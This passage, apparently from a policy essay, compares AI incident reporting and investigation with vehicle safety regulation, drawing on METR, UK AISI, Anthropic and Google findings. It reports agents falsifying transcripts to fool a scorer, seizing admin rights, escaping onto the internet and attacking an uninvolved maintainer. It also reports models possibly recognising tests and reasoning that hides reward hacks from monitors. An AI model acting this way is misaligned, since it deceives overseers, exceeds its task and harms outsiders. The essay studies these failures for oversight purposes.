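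The agents had also tampered with the evidence. In their written reasoning, they assumed the scorer would check the transcripts for cheating, so they looked for ways to falsify them. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries. All the cases METR found were small and easy to spot, but it could not rule out that agents had altered other records. By OpenAI's account, agents had obtained administrator rights over the system that stored the message board by 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the board. Vehicle rules require manufacturers to protect recorders against tampering, but their drafters had tampering by people in mind. An agent's recorder would have to run on a system the agent can't access.

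There was also too much text for the three investigators to read in their six days at OpenAI, so they delegated much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents made errors that the investigators took some time to notice, and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. An investigator can learn much less from a log of 17 kinds of event, but can read all of it.

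A record can also prevent harm only if somebody reads it in time. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that its current monitoring of written reasoning, which was not running at the time, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The physicist Barak Shoshany had cited the incident in calling containment and monitoring "disproven". Henry has the better argument on monitoring, because the incident can't show that an unused method fails. But OpenAI's statement is also untested, since it describes what a monitor would have done.

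### Which incidents a company must report

The EU code gives signatories two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. It allows more time after a death than NHTSA does, but the report should include a root cause analysis, for which NHTSA's crash form has no field. The analysis should cover the model's outputs, the inputs that led to them and any safeguard that failed.

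The code and SB 53 require reporting mainly when harm has already happened. In the UK incident, the attack failed and nobody was hurt, so a developer could probably have withheld it under either. NHTSA's crash-reporting order has a similar gap, as the case of Waymo and the school buses showed. The public knows about the UK incident because UK AISI, which ran the test, chose to publish its findings on 4 August. Its *Incident Report* dates the discovery to 28 July.

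The Hugging Face break-in looks like a cybersecurity breach that a signatory would have to report within five days. But METR estimates that about 95% of the agents involved were instances of an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend for production. The AI Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. It is arguable whether that exception covers a test in which agents escape onto the real internet. OpenAI's duty to report is clearest for the remaining 5%, which were instances of a public product.

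California's definition leaves similar doubt. Most of its categories require death, injury or a catastrophe, but one covers a model that deceives its developer to defeat the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour. Falsifying transcripts could qualify, because the test was designed to measure hacking skill rather than elicit deception. But the deception must also show that catastrophic risk has materially increased, and a company could reasonably deny that a few small falsifications show this.

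A deadline that starts when a company learns of an incident is of little use if the company doesn't search the records that show it. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which its models might have reached the internet, and found three cases of unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts, and that in August the company found a fourth case in them, from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Ford learned late of two fatal crashes because it lacked the data, but Anthropic had the record of the fourth case for seven months before noticing it.

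### Replaying the UK incident

A safety case for an agent would need a claim such as "the model stays within the limits of its task". The UK institute's follow-up investigation, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), shows how hard it would be to support such a claim. The researchers used a form of altered replay. During long tasks, the model's work so far is condensed into a summary from which it continues. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code and inserted facts into it, for example that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. With each version, they let the model continue for up to 50 steps in a simulated environment and separately asked it whether the attack was within the rules and would harm anyone.

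With about four added facts, most of the model's answers described the attack as harmful and out of scope, but even with 16 it carried on with the attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 runs. An assessor who relied on the model's answers would have approved a model that went on to attack. Five other models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, also often attacked in circumstances where their answers described the attack as harmful.

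This result resembles the finding that editing a driving model's reasoning trace often barely changes its planned path. But a language model can detect that its surroundings are simulated and may then behave differently, so the researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of the replay.

Testing a system instead of questioning it has a related problem. Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 invented scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, and its successor Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3%. If a retrained driving network improved this much, an authority might accept the result as evidence of a repair. But the possibility of an alignment test came up in Mythos 5's written reasoning in only 2% of runs, and much more often in that of the newer Anthropic models. The researchers therefore can't tell whether the newer models behave better or have become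 better at recognising tests. Inspectors who run confirmatory tests on a track can usually assume that the car hasn't recognised the test and started driving more carefully.

For now, developers have wide freedom over how to make this argument. Signatories to the EU code are asked to explain in a report why a model's risks are acceptable and to name conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. They are also generally expected to involve outside evaluators. The resulting report is close to a safety case, but the Commission does not have to approve it before the model is released. SB 53 requires the largest developers to disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but doesn't require them to use any. Google DeepMind has argued in a published safety case that a model lacks the ability to scheme against its developers, and outside researchers have reviewed it, but no law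 required the publication or the review.

### Investigation by invitation

On paper, the Commission's powers over general models compare well with NHTSA's. The Commission can demand documents, appoint independent experts and require access to a model, including its source code. These powers have applied only since August 2026, and the investigations of the July incidents show how much investigators depend on consent when they lack such powers.

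OpenAI invited METR to investigate and, by METR's account, was forthcoming, sharing over a thousand unredacted transcripts and adding more when METR pointed out gaps. But OpenAI had the right to redact non-public information from METR's published findings, and it limited the report to 30 raw excerpts of the agents' reasoning. METR says that nothing important to its conclusions was removed apart from the redactions it marks. It stands by those conclusions but admits that it took care not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators. The NTSB doesn't have to worry about this, because companies can't decline its investigations.

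The most serious gap was that the investigators could not run experiments. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the research model after the incident, so METR could not query it, and OpenAI told METR that its own researchers couldn't either. The investigators could read what the agents had written but could not rerun the agents with one fact changed. Encrypting a dangerous model is sensible, but investigators then need a secure way to run it, much as EU inspectors can examine confidential vehicle documents at the manufacturer's site.

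Even with access to the model, the UK institute could not establish the root cause. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded finishing the task too strongly, but they describe their evidence as indirect because they lacked information about that training. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent researchers to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the planned fixes would address the cause. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months. Its agreement with Anthropic, which covers Anthropic's own incidents, initially runs for eight weeks and can be extended only if both sides agree.

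### When the record is the model's own writing

Both investigations relied heavily on written reasoning, as Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge. They could not have understood the incident without it, yet they had no clear way to verify it. Depending on the model, only 11 to 57% of the runs in which it attacked contained any reasoning about harm. Mythos 5 often wrote that its target was simulated, but gave poor reasons. For instance, it inferred from a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant that the maintainer was not human, although human programmers use such assistants too.

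Training can make a model's written reasoning a less reliable record of its behavior. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) examines a small training run, outside any production model, in which a penalty for reward hacking (scoring well through a shortcut instead of doing the task) also affected the model's written reasoning. According to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words related to hacking became 61% less frequent during training, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention grew from 11.2% to 36.4%.

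These figures allow a rough estimate of what a monitor would have seen. Suppose the model hacked 100 tasks at the start, and hacks rose in line with the signs of hacking, to 126. The reasoning would have mentioned 89 hacks at the start and 80 at the end. Anyone relying on the reasoning would have reported that hacking fell by 10%, even though unmentioned hacks had quadrupled, from 11 to 46. In a comparable run without the pressure on the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, which supports Google's conclusion that the pressure caused the decline. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, cite the run as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

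Nvidia saw a milder form of this when it rewarded a driving model for the quality of its text and the text became a less accurate guide to the model's driving. If a regulator required agents to keep a readable record and then punished developers for what it contained, developers would have a reason to train agents to leave evidence out. One remedy is to require the record but forbid its use as a training target, which none of the duties described here does.

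Reading the network's internal activity would avoid the problem if the tools were good enough. Anthropic's researchers have built one that translates this activity into text, described by Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One model, $V$, turns the activity $h$ into a description, and another, $R$, tries to rebuild the activity from the description alone. Training reduces the error

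$$\lVert h - R(V(h)) \rVert^2.$$

A low error shows that the description carries information about the activity, but the formula doesn't require each sentence to be true. The researchers say training does not explicitly reward faithfulness, and they check important findings by other methods. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases where the model had apparently registered that it was being tested but had not written this in its output.

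*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic's team was turning from a complete account of how networks work towards safety uses within about 18 months. Interpretability tools already support monitors that the company runs in production, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Lindsey says the work is urgent because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. The full records that now make text-based agents easier to investigate than cars may therefore become less informative. Nobody has yet tried interpretability on an incident as large as the Hugging Face attack, and Henry found no mention of it in METR's 91 pages.

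### Whether vehicles are a good model

For years, people have proposed applying methods from transport safety to algorithms and robots. In 2016 the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman called for a National Algorithms Safety Board, modelled on the NTSB. In 2017 Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka argued that robots and autonomous systems should carry an "ethical black box", like an aircraft's flight recorder. In a 2023 article for *IEEE Spectrum*, the former NHTSA adviser Missy Cummings argued that driving networks and language models both make statistical guesses, without judgment about unfamiliar situations, and that regulators of language models should learn from the failures of driving networks.

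The main argument against extending type approval to general models comes from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, although they were writing about model-level safety in general, not vehicle rules. *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024) argues that whether a model's output is harmful depends on who uses it and for what, so nobody can settle a model's safety by examining the model alone. A car has one task and a defined ODD, whereas the same language model can be used to write a poem or attack a server.

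Harm from general AI is also harder to count. The EU's indicative figure for driverless vehicles, one death in ten million hours, depends on a clearly defined event and a clear measure of exposure. Anthropic's searches had no such measure of exposure. One found three incidents among 141,000 transcripts, or one in 47,000, and a wider one found four among 481 million, or one in 120 million. The rates differ by a factor of more than 2,500 because the wider search included many transcripts that offered little opportunity for such an incident. Neither rate measures risk per hour of use. The 60% figure for Mythos 5 doesn't either, because the researchers chose scenarios likely to provoke the behaviour.

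The third difference is that regulators can compare an autonomous vehicle with a competent and careful driver, but they have no equivalent benchmark for a general model, because no human does everything that it does.

These objections are stronger against approving a model once for all its uses than against setting rules for a particular deployment. The safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf proposed in 2023 that developers define an ODD for AI systems too, and an agent used to test one company's network has a fairly clear one. The agent also has a human baseline, because a competent security tester would stop on learning that the target was an uninvolved person. A regulator could hold the agent to that standard, count its breaches per thousand assignments and require a record of each.

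The case for requiring a recorder and access after an incident depends even less on the task being bounded. METR needed timestamps, complete logs and a model it could rerun, and would have needed them whatever the agents had been doing.
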